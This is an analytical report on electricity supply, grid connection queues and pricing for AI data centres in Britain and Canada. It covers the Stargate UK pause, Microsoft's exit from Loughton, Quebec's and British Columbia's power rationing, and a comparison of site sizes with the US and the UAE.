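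Britain already has about 1.6 GW of data centres, according to evidence to a House of Commons committee. That is twice Norway's capacity. But two of Britain's most prominent AI projects stalled in 2026. OpenAI paused Stargate UK in April, and Microsoft pulled out of a planned campus at Loughton in Essex in October after the site's grid connection was delayed by years.

### Stargate UK

OpenAI, Nscale and Nvidia announced Stargate UK in September 2025, during President Trump's state visit. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) describes running the company's models on chips inside Britain for customers who care which country's law applies, such as public services, banks and national security bodies. OpenAI would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 GPUs in the first quarter of 2026, and the number could grow to 31,000 over time. The announcement named only one site, Cobalt Park, near Newcastle.

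The project would not have needed much power. Nscale's plan for Loughton works out at about 2.2 kilowatts per GPU. At that ratio, 8,000 GPUs would draw about 17 MW, and 31,000 would draw about 67 MW, which is less than a third of the 230 MW planned at Narvik.

Nscale (2025) included all 31,000 in what it called a "historic commitment" of up to 58,640 GPUs for Britain. Another 23,040 were for Loughton and 4,600 for an Nvidia cloud service. More than half of the commitment was therefore chips that OpenAI had only agreed to consider.

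OpenAI paused the project on 9 April 2026, just after the quarter in which the first chips were due. It said it would go ahead under "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy". Little work had begun. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* found no planning applications and no construction for new data centre capacity at Cobalt Park. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI apparently never visited the site of its flagship UK AI project* (2026), the Guardian later reported that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key site before the announcement.

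Press reports linked OpenAI's complaint about regulation to copyright, because Britain has not settled whether developers may train models on copyrighted work without permission. That is a weak reason for pausing Stargate UK, whose stated purpose was to run models that had already been trained. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, told Computer Weekly that the regulatory argument was "laughable" given the rules elsewhere in Europe, but he thought energy costs might well have deterred OpenAI.

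Another explanation, from Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026), is that OpenAI was reining in its spending before a share listing. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer for the British government, also thought the coming listing had made OpenAI more cautious. He considered the concerns about energy and copyright real but "unlikely to be the whole story", and suggested that OpenAI might also be pressing the government for clearer support.

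The timing favours the spending explanation. British power was already expensive when OpenAI announced the project, and the wholesale price rose by only about a fifth between the second quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Within a week of the pause, news emerged that OpenAI had also failed to reach an agreement at Narvik, where power is far cheaper. Energy costs may still explain why a company looking for savings paused its British project.

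### Why British electricity costs so much

British industrial electricity costs more than four times as much as in the United States, Norway, Sweden or Finland, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). American industrial customers pay about 8 US cents per kWh, so the British price would be at least 32 cents.

Gas is a large part of the reason. As in the Nordic market, the most expensive power station needed in a given hour tends to set the wholesale price for every station. Britain has a lot of wind power, some nuclear and very little hydropower, so it often needs gas-fired stations to meet the last part of demand.

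Suppose gas costs £30 per MWh. A gas-fired power station that turns half of the fuel's energy into electricity burns £60 of gas for each MWh it sells and might pay another £20 for its carbon emissions, so it needs a price of about £80. A wind farm selling in the same hour also gets £80, although its running costs are close to zero.

Many newer wind farms have government-backed contracts that guarantee them a fixed price. When the market price is higher, they pay back the difference, and when it is lower, customers fund a top-up. This partly protects customers from expensive gas, but it also means that low wholesale prices in a windy week reduce bills by less than one might expect.

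Network and policy charges come on top of the wholesale price. Network charges pay for the lines and for balancing supply and demand. Balancing includes paying Scottish wind farms to switch off when the lines south are full, and paying other power stations to replace their output. Policy charges pay for renewable subsidies and for keeping enough power stations available in winter. British wholesale power averaged about 12 US cents per kWh in the first half of 2026, so these charges, along with taxes and suppliers' costs, probably make up more than half of a typical industrial bill.

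Scotland often has more wind power than it can use or export, as northern Norway does with hydropower. But Great Britain is a single price area, and in 2025 the government decided against splitting it. A data centre beside a Scottish wind farm therefore pays the same wholesale price as one in London.

For a large AI site, the difference from American prices is big enough to matter. At Narvik's planned rate of use, 67 MW of chips would consume about 460 GWh a year:

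460,000 MWh × $240 per MWh = about $110 million a year

By Epoch AI's estimate of $29 billion per gigawatt, the same 67 MW would cost about $1.9 billion to build and equip, or $390 million a year over five years. Paying British prices would add more than a quarter to that annual cost. This is probably an upper estimate, because a large data centre can often get better terms than the average industrial customer, and chips used mainly to answer users' requests would be idle more of the time. But OpenAI's complaint about energy costs was reasonable.

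### Loughton

Nscale planned 50 MW at Loughton, on the edge of London, with room to expand to 90 MW. The buildings now under construction at Narvik have twice that capacity. Nscale said the Loughton site would house the UK's largest AI supercomputer. Its 23,040 Nvidia chips would arrive in early 2027 and run Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Microsoft was the only publicly announced customer, according to *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center* (Collins, 2026).

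The project was late before anyone reported a problem with the grid. In March 2026 a Guardian reporter visited the site and found a working scaffolding yard. By April Nscale had moved the opening from 2026 to the second quarter of 2027, a delay it said would let it use newer chips. The project still lacked full planning permission, according to National Technology News' *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK project over energy costs and regulation*.

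By the summer Nscale had planning permission and an agreement for a 90 MW connection, but the power was not going to arrive on time. In July, *Nscale's £2bn UK data centre hit by grid delays* (Pratty, 2026) relayed reports that the site would miss its 2027 opening. In late September, *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the delay might last into the next decade. On 18 October the Telegraph reported that Microsoft had ended the deal.

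Microsoft confirmed the next day that it had pulled out, according to the AFP story *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). "This decision relates to a single site," a spokesperson told Patrizio (2026), in *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays*. Nscale confirmed a grid problem, which it described as "London-wide", and said it was still committed to Loughton and was looking for other sources of power.

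The date in the 2030s comes from newspapers, which say grid officials gave it to Nscale. The explanation that Microsoft left because of the delay also comes from newspapers, as neither company's statement gives a reason. It is still very likely right, because Nscale responded to questions about Microsoft's exit by talking about the grid, and *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the two companies are still working together in Norway, Portugal and the United States. Microsoft's growing caution about Nscale's projects may have made the decision easier.

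Nscale has discussed on-site power with Bloom Energy, a Californian maker of fuel cells. More than 100 British projects are considering gas generation while they wait for a grid connection, according to The Next Web's *Britain’s flagship AI data centre can’t get the power to switch on*. On-site generation would let them start sooner and avoid some network charges, but they would still be buying gas, which makes British electricity expensive.

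### Clearing the connection queue

Loughton had a real site and a customer that could pay, but it was competing with many other projects for grid capacity. Ofgem, the energy regulator, says large users' contracted connection requests rose from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025. The transmission queue includes 315 data centre projects requesting about 73 GW, while Britain's peak demand is about 45 GW, according to Envirotec's *Ofgem proposes grid connection fees to deter speculative data centre projects* (2026). The average request is about 230 MW, the same as Narvik. Data centres wait up to eight years for a connection, according to Wired-Gov's *Ofgem outlines next steps for demand connections reforms* (2026).

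Ofgem, the government and the national system operator are working on a reform in three parts:

- "Curate" would remove projects that are unlikely to be built.
- "Plan" would let the government give priority to projects it considers strategic.
- "Connect" would speed up the physical work of connecting them.

In July 2026 Ofgem proposed charging developers of large data centres a fee of £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt when they accept a connection offer. Developers would get the money back once their site had power and lose it if they left the queue early. To keep their place, they would also have to show progress on finance, customers and equipment orders.

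At 90 MW, Loughton would have paid a fee of £21 million to £64 million. A serious developer could afford that, since Ofgem puts the fee at 2.5% to 7.5% of an average project's cost. But if every data centre in the transmission queue stayed, together they would have to put down £17 billion to £52 billion, so many would probably leave. In *Pay to Stay* (2026), the law firm Slaughter and May expects an "outright cull" but is less sure how viable projects will fare.

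As in Norway, a fee can remove speculative projects but can't provide the lines and substations that serious ones need. It would help a project like Loughton only if the developers who withdrew had been holding capacity in the same area. London already has about 1 GW of data centres, and demand there could grow by 8 to 11 GW by 2050, according to New Energy World's *Great Britain moves to expel speculative data centre projects* (2026).

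By late 2026 the reform had delivered little for data centres. Ofgem's consultation closed on 16 September, and the fee was still a proposal when Microsoft left Loughton a month later. Ofgem says wider connection reforms have already brought forward 7.8 GW of projects by an average of six years. But a similar effect for large electricity users is still only an expectation, which suggests most of the 7.8 GW is power stations and storage.

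### AI Growth Zones

AI Growth Zones are areas where the government promises data centres easier planning approval and better access to power. In November 2025 it also promised electricity discounts for zones in Scotland and northern England, where new demand can use power that the grid cannot always carry south. The discounts, due to start in 2027, would give developers some of the benefit of a separate northern price area.

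The zone in north-east England, which includes Cobalt Park, shows that a designation may change little at first. The government said the zone could attract up to £20 billion. Through a freedom of information request, the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption learned that this was an official estimate of the investment needed to use the site's electricity supply, and that companies had not committed the money. Ten large data centres there had received planning permission six months before the zone existed, and developers planned no others, according to *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026).

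EuropeanPowell advised on Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out*, which criticises the whole programme, so this account is partisan. But the explanation of the £20 billion came from the government. The zone could still be useful if it gets power to buildings that already have planning permission, since Loughton shows that permission is not enough.

In Scotland, the Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026) announced new money and more than 3,400 supported jobs in August 2026. Even if all £300 million went into data centres, it would pay for only about 32 MW at roughly £9.5 million per megawatt, the average cost implied by Ofgem's fee. Neither announcement shows that a zone has brought new AI capacity into operation.

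The government's needs are much larger. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (October 2026) estimates that Britain requires 6 GW of AI data centre capacity by 2030. Even if all of today's 1.6 GW counted towards that, the country would have to add more than 1 GW a year. The covenant offers extra government help to strategic data centres that meet tests such as investing locally and covering the energy costs they create. These conditions may make the projects more popular, but they limit how far the government can cut the data centres' electricity bills without passing the cost to other customers.

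British announcements also need more checking than they have received. In March 2026 the Guardian found that the government had described a £1.9 billion investment contract with Nscale that nobody had signed. The technology department admitted it was "not playing an active role in auditing these commitments".

### Price, delay and the power claim

Britain is strong evidence that an ally can be friendly and want the investment yet still be unable to supply the power. It is weaker evidence on whether price or delay matters more. Microsoft agreed to a British site when power there was already expensive, and left after the grid connection was delayed into the 2030s, which supports the earlier calculation that an early start is usually worth more than cheap electricity. Stargate UK is harder to interpret because OpenAI was also trying to limit its spending.

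Both projects depended on Nscale, which has also been late in Norway, so the developer may have caused some of the trouble. A better-run project could still have faced the same grid delay at Loughton, though it might have avoided that delay by choosing a site outside London. Nscale says it is looking at other sites in the UK.

British electricity prices are a poor guide to prices in a country with surplus hydropower, where gas has much less influence on them. But more hydropower would not solve Loughton's immediate problem, which is its grid connection. A developer in Norway or Sweden could still face a similar delay, even though its electricity would be cheaper.

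Other allies may be able to take projects that Britain loses. Nscale is investing €695 million in Portugal, also a NATO member, to supply Microsoft with 66,000 Nvidia chips at Sines, nearly three times the number planned for Loughton.

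## Canada: provincial hydropower, rationing and gas

Canada offers much of what Norway does and borders the United States. Hydropower supplies about 60% of its electricity, its winters are cold and it is a founding member of NATO. British Columbia and Alberta share a western grid with American states, Manitoba and Ontario share an eastern one, and Quebec runs its own grid but trades power across the border. A campus near Montreal could serve users in New York with far less delay than one in Narvik.

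Canada has no national grid queue. The constitution gives the provinces control over sites and facilities for generating electricity, and provincially owned utilities run most of the big dams. The federal government regulates power lines that cross the border and can help pay for chips, but it can't make a provincial utility connect a data centre. A developer therefore has to deal with each province's rules, which differ as much as those of separate countries.

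### How Quebec ran out of spare power

Ten years ago Quebec had more electricity than it could easily sell. T&D World's *Hydro-Québec anticipates moderate growth* reports that Hydro-Québec, the provincial utility, expected an average surplus of 11.3 TWh a year from 2017 to 2026. That would have run about 1.6 GW of data centres at Narvik's planned rate of use. The utility launched a campaign to attract data centres.

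Hydro-Québec's *Nouveau tarif CD applicable aux centres de données* (February 2026), a filing to the provincial energy regulator, referred to the end of the utility's electricity surpluses. According to its supply update, *État d’avancement 2025 du Plan d’approvisionnement 2023-2032* (October 2025), existing sources and short-term purchases would provide enough energy to meet annual demand until the end of 2028. But Quebec heats most of its homes with electricity, and the utility would need new capacity from the winter of 2028–29 to meet demand in the coldest hours. It expects sales in Quebec to grow from 182 TWh in 2025 to 228 TWh in 2035.

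The weather has further tightened Quebec's power supply. Hydro-Québec (2026) said that little water had flowed into its reservoirs over the previous three years. During the cold winter of 2026 it cut short-term exports and bought more power from elsewhere, even at high prices, a sign that it had little water to spare.

Quebec has also promised power to the United States. In June 2026 Hydro-Québec began supplying part of the New York metropolitan area over a new line, under a contract for about 10.4 TWh a year, enough for six and a half campuses the size of Narvik's first 230 MW. A second new line, to New England, carries nearly as much. Some of the old surplus therefore still exists but is already sold to American customers.

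### How Quebec chooses its data centres

Any new project of 5 MW or more needs approval from Quebec's economy and energy minister. BLG's *Data centre regulation in Québec* (2026), a guide by a Canadian law firm, describes the process:

1. The developer applies to both the ministry and the utility, setting out how much power the project needs and what it would do for Quebec.
2. The government and Hydro-Québec compare it with other applications. They look at jobs, investment, environmental effects, efficiency and the use of waste heat, and favour projects with the greatest benefit per megawatt.
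3. The minister refuses the application, defers it or gives preliminary approval.
4. After preliminary approval, the developer has to meet conditions by a deadline, which may include financial guarantees. The final approval can add binding milestones.

Applying early therefore gives a developer no right to the power. A large AI campus is also at a disadvantage when projects compete on jobs per megawatt, because a typical 100 MW data centre would support only about 126 direct jobs in Quebec.

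The government has used this power to turn projects away. Gouvernement du Québec's *Une première sélection de projets industriels de plus de 5 MW* (2023) reports that the government accepted 11 of 21 industrial projects in its first selection, allocating 956 MW of the 2,671 MW requested. The government's *Raccordement d’une puissance de 5 MW et plus* describes a list of possible projects totalling more than 14,800 MW, well over a third of the province's peak demand. The government had refused another 24 projects outright.

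In May 2026 Bernard Drainville, the minister at the time, took a draft regulation to cabinet that would close two gaps. Drainville (2026) explains in *Projet de règlement d'application de l'article 76* that some companies had split their requests to stay under 5 MW. The draft would add up all of a company's requests for the same use and site over four years. It would also require approval when a customer changes what it uses the power for, as when a paper mill becomes a data centre. Requests of up to 50 MW for housing, public health and education projects, and electric public transport would not need approval.

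The rule on changes of use matters because companies can avoid the queue by reusing old industrial connections. Decoder.ca's *Quebec Megawatts Move to Data Centres* (2026) reports that Bitfarms, a cryptocurrency miner, is converting eight Quebec sites with 170 MW to AI and other high-performance computing. The draft specifically names this kind of conversion, so Bitfarms would probably need the minister's approval.

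Approved data centres are allowed to draw much more power than they use. In 2025 the 20 large customers in Hydro-Québec's filing together drew at most 187 MW but had permission for about 660 MW. The unused power, about 470 MW, is twice Narvik's grid reservation. But it is spread over many sites, each authorised for an average of only 33 MW, so no single site would have enough for a frontier campus.

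Quebec's whole data centre sector is small by the standards of frontier AI. In July 2024 its peak draw was 130 MW, according to the Bibliothèque de l’Assemblée nationale du Québec, the provincial parliament's library. Two years later Hydro-Québec put it at about 200 MW, spread over 80 data centres (Assouline, 2026, *Demande d’accès à l’information DAI-2026-0245*). One campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about five times as much computing hardware.

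### A price based on new power

Quebec also wants data centres to pay more. They now pay about 6 Canadian cents per kWh, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Hydro-Quebec to face off against industry actors like Google* (2026). Hydro-Québec's *A new rate for data centres and a rate adjustment for blockchains* (2026) proposes an average of 13 cents, or roughly 9 US cents, for data centres of 5 MW or more.

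The old rate reflects the average cost of all Quebec's power, including cheap power from dams built decades ago, while the new one would reflect the cost of adding supply. Hydro-Québec estimates that cost at 12 cents per kWh for energy plus 2 cents for winter capacity, slightly more than the rate it proposes.

A campus using 1.59 TWh a year, as Narvik would at 230 MW, would pay about C$103 million a year less at 6.5 cents per kWh than at the proposed 13 cents. If new supply costs 13 cents, other customers would have to cover that gap. Spread over all the electricity sold in Quebec, it would add about 0.06 cents per kWh. That would hardly affect household bills, but ten such campuses would add more than half a cent per kWh.

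The new tariff would also penalise developers who reserve power and don't use it. Each data centre would commit to a ten-year schedule for its power use. If its peak in any year fell below 60% of the planned figure, it would pay C$92.28 for every kilowatt below that threshold. A campus that planned for 200 MW but reached only 80 MW would be 40 MW short and owe about C$3.7 million. A data centre that exceeded its schedule by more than 10% would pay double the energy charge on the excess. Developers in Norway face no comparable penalties.

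Quebec may not adopt the tariff. Google is among its opponents at the regulator's hearing, which was still under way in early December 2026. In October a Quebec judge struck down two government decrees supporting the increases, ruling that ministers may express concerns to the regulator but can't dictate the result (BNN Bloomberg's *Hydro-Québec to boost rates for data centres despite court ruling*, 2026). Hydro-Québec kept its request despite the ruling, and BLG expected a decision by the end of the year or in early 2027.

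At 13 cents, Quebec power would cost slightly more than American industrial customers pay on average, but Hydro-Québec's analysts told the hearing it would still be cheaper than in most neighbouring areas. They also said higher costs may not deter developers, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Google, other industry actors prepare to face Hydro-Québec in data centres hearing* (2026). They are probably right about AI companies, because the extra C$103 million (about US$75 million) is roughly 6% of the annual equipment cost of a campus like Narvik, by the five-year rule of thumb used earlier.

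Some observers see the new price as a sign that Quebec welcomes data centres. In *Quebec shut the door on crypto* (Patriquin, 2026), a commentary in the business publication The Logic, Martin Patriquin argues that the province is now open to AI after turning cryptocurrency miners away. As premier, François Legault told the provincial parliament that data centres were ready to pay high prices, according to a transcript published by the Gouvernement du Québec (2026). The opposition politician André Fortin replied that Quebec was losing projects to Ontario because it had no power for them.

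Both descriptions are partly true. Hydro-Québec expects data centres' peak demand to reach about 1,000 MW by 2035, five times today's level. That would still be less than 3% of the 38,000 MW that the province drew on cold days in January 2026 (Electricity Forum, *Hydro-Quebec posts record investments to strengthen grid and EV readiness*, 2026).

### British Columbia's auction

British Columbia is making AI companies compete for a fixed amount of power. Hydro-Québec's review of other provinces lists 300 MW for AI data centres and 100 MW for other data centres, both allocated by auction from 2026. Cryptocurrency miners can't bid. When the province announced the scheme in 2025, it said it would also weigh benefits such as keeping data in Canada, so the highest bid may not win.

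The 300 MW block is larger than Narvik's first stage and could power one substantial campus if a single bidder won all of it. But the province presented the two blocks as its offer for two years, and several companies may share them, so a developer could hardly plan a gigawatt campus around them.

At Narvik's rate of use, the scheme's 400 MW of data centres would still consume about 2.8 TWh a year, more than half the expected output of Site C, a large dam that British Columbia finished in 2025 after a decade of construction. The province has had to import electricity in recent dry years. In 2024 its utility, BC Hydro, invited private companies to sell it power for the first time in 15 years, according to Mondaq, a legal news service.

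In British Columbia, mines, gas-export plants and ordinary factories don't have to take part in the auction that limits data centres. The province has said it wants power for these industries, and it is planning a major new transmission line for those in the northwest.

### Manitoba's shrinking margin

Manitoba gets nearly all its electricity from hydropower and has long sold the excess to American utilities. This surplus makes it attractive as a host for AI compute, though its size varies with rainfall and season. Manitoba still has energy to export in a year of average rainfall but has much less in a drought. Its utility, Manitoba Hydro, lost money in 2023–24 because low water cut its exports. On the coldest winter evenings, generating capacity limits how much power the province can spare.

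Capacity is the tightest of the three. Manitoba Hydro has warned that it may need new generating capacity by about 2030, and it plans up to 500 MW of gas turbines at Brandon. A single 230 MW campus would use almost half of that capacity. Because Manitoba needs gas plants to meet winter peaks, it has little firm hydropower to promise to a customer that draws power around the clock.

In 2022 Manitoba stopped connecting new cryptocurrency miners after enquiries reached about 4,600 MW, most of the province's total generating capacity. According to Hydro-Québec, both Manitoba and Ontario had declared a moratorium by February 2026 while they worked out their data centre policies. If so, Ontario may not have been as easy an alternative as Fortin suggested.

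### Alberta's offer of gas

Alberta has very little hydropower but abundant natural gas. Private companies can build power stations in its competitive electricity market, and the provincial government wants AI data centres. BLG contrasts Alberta's flexibility with Quebec's tighter control, but notes that greater use of fossil fuels raises environmental concerns.

Even so, the Alberta grid can't connect every project that applies. In June 2025 its operator, the Alberta Electric System Operator (AESO), set a temporary limit of 1,200 MW on new connections through 2028 for projects of 75 MW or more, which it judged it could connect without putting reliability at risk. Developers had asked for more than 16,000 MW, in a province whose record peak demand was about 12,400 MW. Two projects soon received almost all of the 1,200 MW, with 907 MW going to Greenlight, a planned gas power station and data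 centre site near Edmonton, and 230 MW to the power company TransAlta.

A developer can avoid much of this problem by building its own power station. A campus that never connects to the grid doesn't need a share of the 1,200 MW, but it does need a gas supply, turbines, land and permits, including approval from the provincial utilities commission for the power station.

The fuel is very cheap. Alberta gas has often sold for C$2 per gigajoule or less in recent years, and a power station needs about 7 to 10 gigajoules to produce a megawatt-hour:

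C$2 × 7 to 10 gigajoules = C$14 to C$20 per MWh

That is less than a sixth of Quebec's proposed C$130. But it excludes turbines, maintenance, carbon charges and the spare generators that an isolated site needs, so the difference is much smaller. Data centres of 75 MW or more also face a 2% provincial charge on their investment costs, according to Hydro-Québec's review.

### Wonder Valley

The largest Canadian proposal is Wonder Valley, which the investor Kevin O'Leary announced in December 2024. It would be built near Grande Prairie in northwestern Alberta. The first phase would be 1.4 GW, and the site would eventually have 7.5 GW of its own power, mostly from gas. That is about 60% of the province's record demand.

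The announced budget is too small for a complete AI campus of that size. O'Leary's company put it at about C$70 billion (US$50 billion), which would build and equip about 1.7 GW at Epoch AI's estimate of US$29 billion per gigawatt. The budget may leave out the chips, which a tenant would buy.

Even the first phase may support less computing than its 1.4 GW figure implies. If that figure refers to generator capacity, the usual 30% to 70% margin for on-site power would leave a reliable supply of about 0.8 to 1.1 GW, which would still make the campus one of the largest AI sites in the world.

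Wonder Valley's developers presented the site and the gas supply before naming a tenant. The nearby Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation objected early on that the developers had not properly consulted it, and the dispute could lead to delays or a court case. Until the project has a customer and financing as well as permits, it should count for very little in estimates of Canadian AI capacity.

### Canadian projects and federal money

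| Project | Planned capacity | Named customer | Running | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell AI Fabric, British Columbia | About 500 MW over six sites | Groq, an AI chip company, at the first site | 7 MW | Mid-2025 |
| Greenlight, Alberta | 907 MW from the grid | None | 0 MW | Late 2025 |
| Wonder Valley, Alberta | 7,500 MW | None | 0 MW | 2025 |
| Bitfarms conversions, Quebec | 170 MW | None | Still converting | February 2026 |

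None of these developers announced its project for a frontier AI company. Bell, a Canadian telecoms company, planned more than 400 MW of its total for two sites that were still at the planning stage in 2025. Its first site to open has 7 MW, about as much as Nscale has running at Glomfjord. Frontier models may run in American cloud companies' Canadian data centres, but those are general cloud sites.

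The federal government's main interest is sovereign compute, meaning compute that a country claims to control because of where it is, who owns or runs it, or whose law governs it. In 2024 it set aside C$2 billion for this, including support for commercial data centres, a public supercomputer and help for smaller companies that need computing time. The 2025 budget promised C$926 million over five years for large public AI infrastructure, mostly from money the government had already provisioned.

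These federal sums alone would not pay for a frontier campus. C$2 billion is about US$1.4 billion, enough for roughly 50 MW at Epoch AI's cost estimate, or about a fifth of Narvik's first stage. Private investors could add to the federal money.

The best-known grant also shows how loosely people use the word "sovereign". The government offered Cohere, a Toronto company that makes AI models for businesses, up to C$240 million to buy compute in a new Canadian data centre that CoreWeave, an American neocloud, would run. Cohere trains its own models, though on a much smaller scale than OpenAI or Anthropic.

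### Scarcity or choice?

Quebec no longer has a surplus of cheap power. Hydro-Québec's decision to cut exports and buy expensive power is strong evidence of this, because it lost the utility money. Manitoba is also close to a physical limit in winter, and in Alberta the AESO bases its limit on what the grid can safely carry.

But Quebec plans to use most of its new power for other things. In its supply update, Hydro-Québec expects sales to large industrial companies to rise by about 20 TWh between 2025 and 2035. Data centres growing from 200 MW to 1,000 MW would add only about 5 or 6 TWh. The forecast can change when an industry grows less than expected. Hydro-Québec cut its industrial forecast for 2032 by 2.3 TWh from the previous year's, largely because it expected fewer battery factories, and raised its data centre forecast by 2.2 TWh.

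More supply might loosen the rationing. Hydro-Québec plans to add 60 TWh by 2035, and an agreement in principle with Newfoundland and Labrador would secure 7,200 MW of hydropower from Labrador until 2075, according to the Gouvernement du Québec's *Le pouvoir québécois* (2025). The same document suggests AI as one use for the extra electricity. But much of the new supply will come from wind, which *A New "Project of the Century"* (Dumont and Jean-Jacobs, 2026) describes as a break with Quebec's reliance on hydropower. New wind farms and dams cost far more than the old dams that made Quebec attractive, so more supply won't return prices to their old level.

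Quebec and British Columbia are therefore rationing power partly by choice. Both still have power for new users, but they have decided that data centres should compete for a limited share of it. Norway's freeze came before its government had decided which data centres it wanted, and the country is only now moving towards such a system. Quebec's approach helps developers because the criteria are public and the price will be known once the regulator decides. But a developer willing to pay that price may still not get enough power, since a single 1 GW campus would need more than all the growth in data-centre demand that Hydro-Québec expects in the province by 2035.

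## Size and speed compared with the United States and the Gulf

The United States already has two AI campuses that each run more than a gigawatt of computing hardware. New Carlisle was the largest at the start of November 2026. By the end of the month, Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2, in Memphis, from 946 MW to 1,246 MW. The 300 MW increase is larger than the first stage planned at Narvik.

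### The sites on one scale

A fair comparison keeps plans and running capacity apart:

| Site | MW announced | MW energised | Next dated stage | Power source | Frontier customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narvik, Norway | 230, with an ambition for 520 | 0 | 100 MW in 2027 | Grid, mostly hydropower | Microsoft; OpenAI may get access through it |
| CoreWeave, southern Norway | 42 | 42 | Unknown | Grid, mostly hydropower | Possibly OpenAI |
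| Forssa, Finland | Nearly 1,000 | 0 | Unknown | Grid | Unknown |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,531 | 1,246 | 1,531 MW in 2027 | On-site gas and grid | SpaceXAI, its owner |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,925 | 1,037 | 1,925 MW in 2028 | Grid | Anthropic |
| Monarch, West Virginia | 1,380, with an ambition for over 8,000 | 0 | First capacity in late 2027 | On-site gas | Anthropic, for about 460 MW |
| UAE–US AI Campus | 5,000, including 1,000 for Stargate UAE | None confirmed | 200 MW in December 2026 | Nuclear, solar and gas | OpenAI |

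For Colossus 2 and New Carlisle, the announced figure is Epoch AI's projection for the finished campus. About 80% of Epoch AI's estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The estimates count only the power used by computing hardware. On that basis, Narvik's 230 MW connection would support roughly 164 to 192 MW. Forssa appears to be the largest project under way in the Nordic countries, Britain or Canada, but its figure is a rough conversion from the electricity it might use.

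Of the three allied sites in the table, only the smallest is running. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway* estimates that the site has 42 MW of hardware and describes OpenAI's use of it as speculative. Colossus 2 has about 30 times as much hardware running.

The gap between finished sizes is smaller but still large. Microsoft, the main customer at Narvik, is building a campus in Wisconsin that Epoch AI expects to reach 2,263 MW in 2028. The campus would then hold 12 to 14 times as much hardware as Narvik's first 230 MW could support.

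Newer chips do more work with the same power, so megawatts understate the computing capacity of sites that open later. Epoch AI therefore also measures sites in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. It projects 265,000 H100-equivalents for Narvik's first 92 MW, slightly more than for the first 200 MW in the UAE, presumably because it expects Narvik to use newer chips.

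According to Epoch AI, New Carlisle was the world's largest AI data center in June 2025, with computing capacity equal to about 300,000 H100s, and the capacity of the largest site has doubled about every seven months since 2024. If Narvik's first buildings open during 2027, they will have about as much computing capacity as the world's largest site had two years earlier.

### The UAE's schedule

The American and Emirati presidents unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 1 GW first phase, now called Stargate UAE, within a planned 5 GW. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 8 December 2026) reported that the two buildings for the first 200 MW were complete, but completed buildings are not necessarily energised capacity.

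Land clearing for those two buildings began in June 2025, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, so they took about 18 months. At Narvik, construction of the first building began in August 2025, and the contractor expects to finish 100 MW in 2027. The UAE has therefore built twice the capacity in the same time or less. Narvik's longer delay came before construction, when two years passed between land clearing and the first building.

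The rest of Stargate UAE is much less certain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the project will reach 1 GW in January 2028, which would take eight more 100 MW buildings. If each takes 18 months to build, work on the last would have had to start by about July 2026. Epoch AI's newest image, from November 2025, three months before the Iran war began, shows no clear sign of further buildings. The estimate looks optimistic.

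Chip supply could also slow the project. According to Epoch AI, reported export agreements would let G42, Oracle or both buy 100,000 advanced chips a year. At the power per chip in Narvik's original plan, 100,000 chips need about 230 MW, so filling a gigawatt at that rate would take more than four years. Newer chips that draw more power would shorten that time.

The war has already changed the plan for the other 4 GW. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the UAE will probably spread the project over several sites instead of building one 26-square-kilometre campus. Planners are considering air defences and underground buildings. Reuters could not establish how much this would add to cost or construction time. G42 said the work was progressing as planned.

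The Emirati project still has political backing that no Nordic developer can match. The president's brother, the national security adviser, controls G42, so the project is unlikely to wait long behind other electricity users. At full size, it could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). Norway froze new grid reservations when running and reserved data centres together came to about 20% of its peak demand.

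The UAE will probably give OpenAI more capacity than Narvik, and sooner. Beyond the first 200 MW, that advantage depends on buildings that may not have been started and on a site that Iran has publicly threatened.

### Where Nscale finds gigawatts

Nscale is building in both Norway and the United States, so the two countries can be compared using the same developer. Its site at Barstow in Texas is the closest match to Narvik. Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding* reports a first stage of 234 MW for Microsoft at Barstow, starting in the third quarter of 2027. The first stages at the two sites are almost the same size and have the same customer, but Nscale plans to expand Barstow to 1.2 GW, more than twice the capacity it hopes to reach at Narvik.

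Nscale's largest project is Monarch, a campus in Mason County, West Virginia, where it plans 1.38 GW of AI computing in the first phase and more than 8 GW in the long run. The campus will have its own gas-fired power station and should start operating in late 2027, according to Sævold (2026), in *Nscale bygger gigantdatasenter i USA med eget gasskraftverk for 640 mrd*.

In August 2026 Aker announced that Nscale had won a six-year contract at Monarch worth about $45 billion. Aker did not name the customer, but a source told Reuters it was Anthropic, according to Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale’s $45bn AI compute contract*. Nscale confirmed this in its prospectus a few weeks later. The contract covers about 460 MW, twice the capacity of the first stage at Narvik.

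Anthropic may take much more. It was in talks for a second building of 460 MW, according to a Bloomberg report cited in an October Reuters story on KSL, *Anthropic, Nscale in talks for new $45 billion AI cloud computing deal*. Anthropic also has the right of first refusal on a third building. If that one were the same size, the three would total 1,380 MW, the whole first phase.

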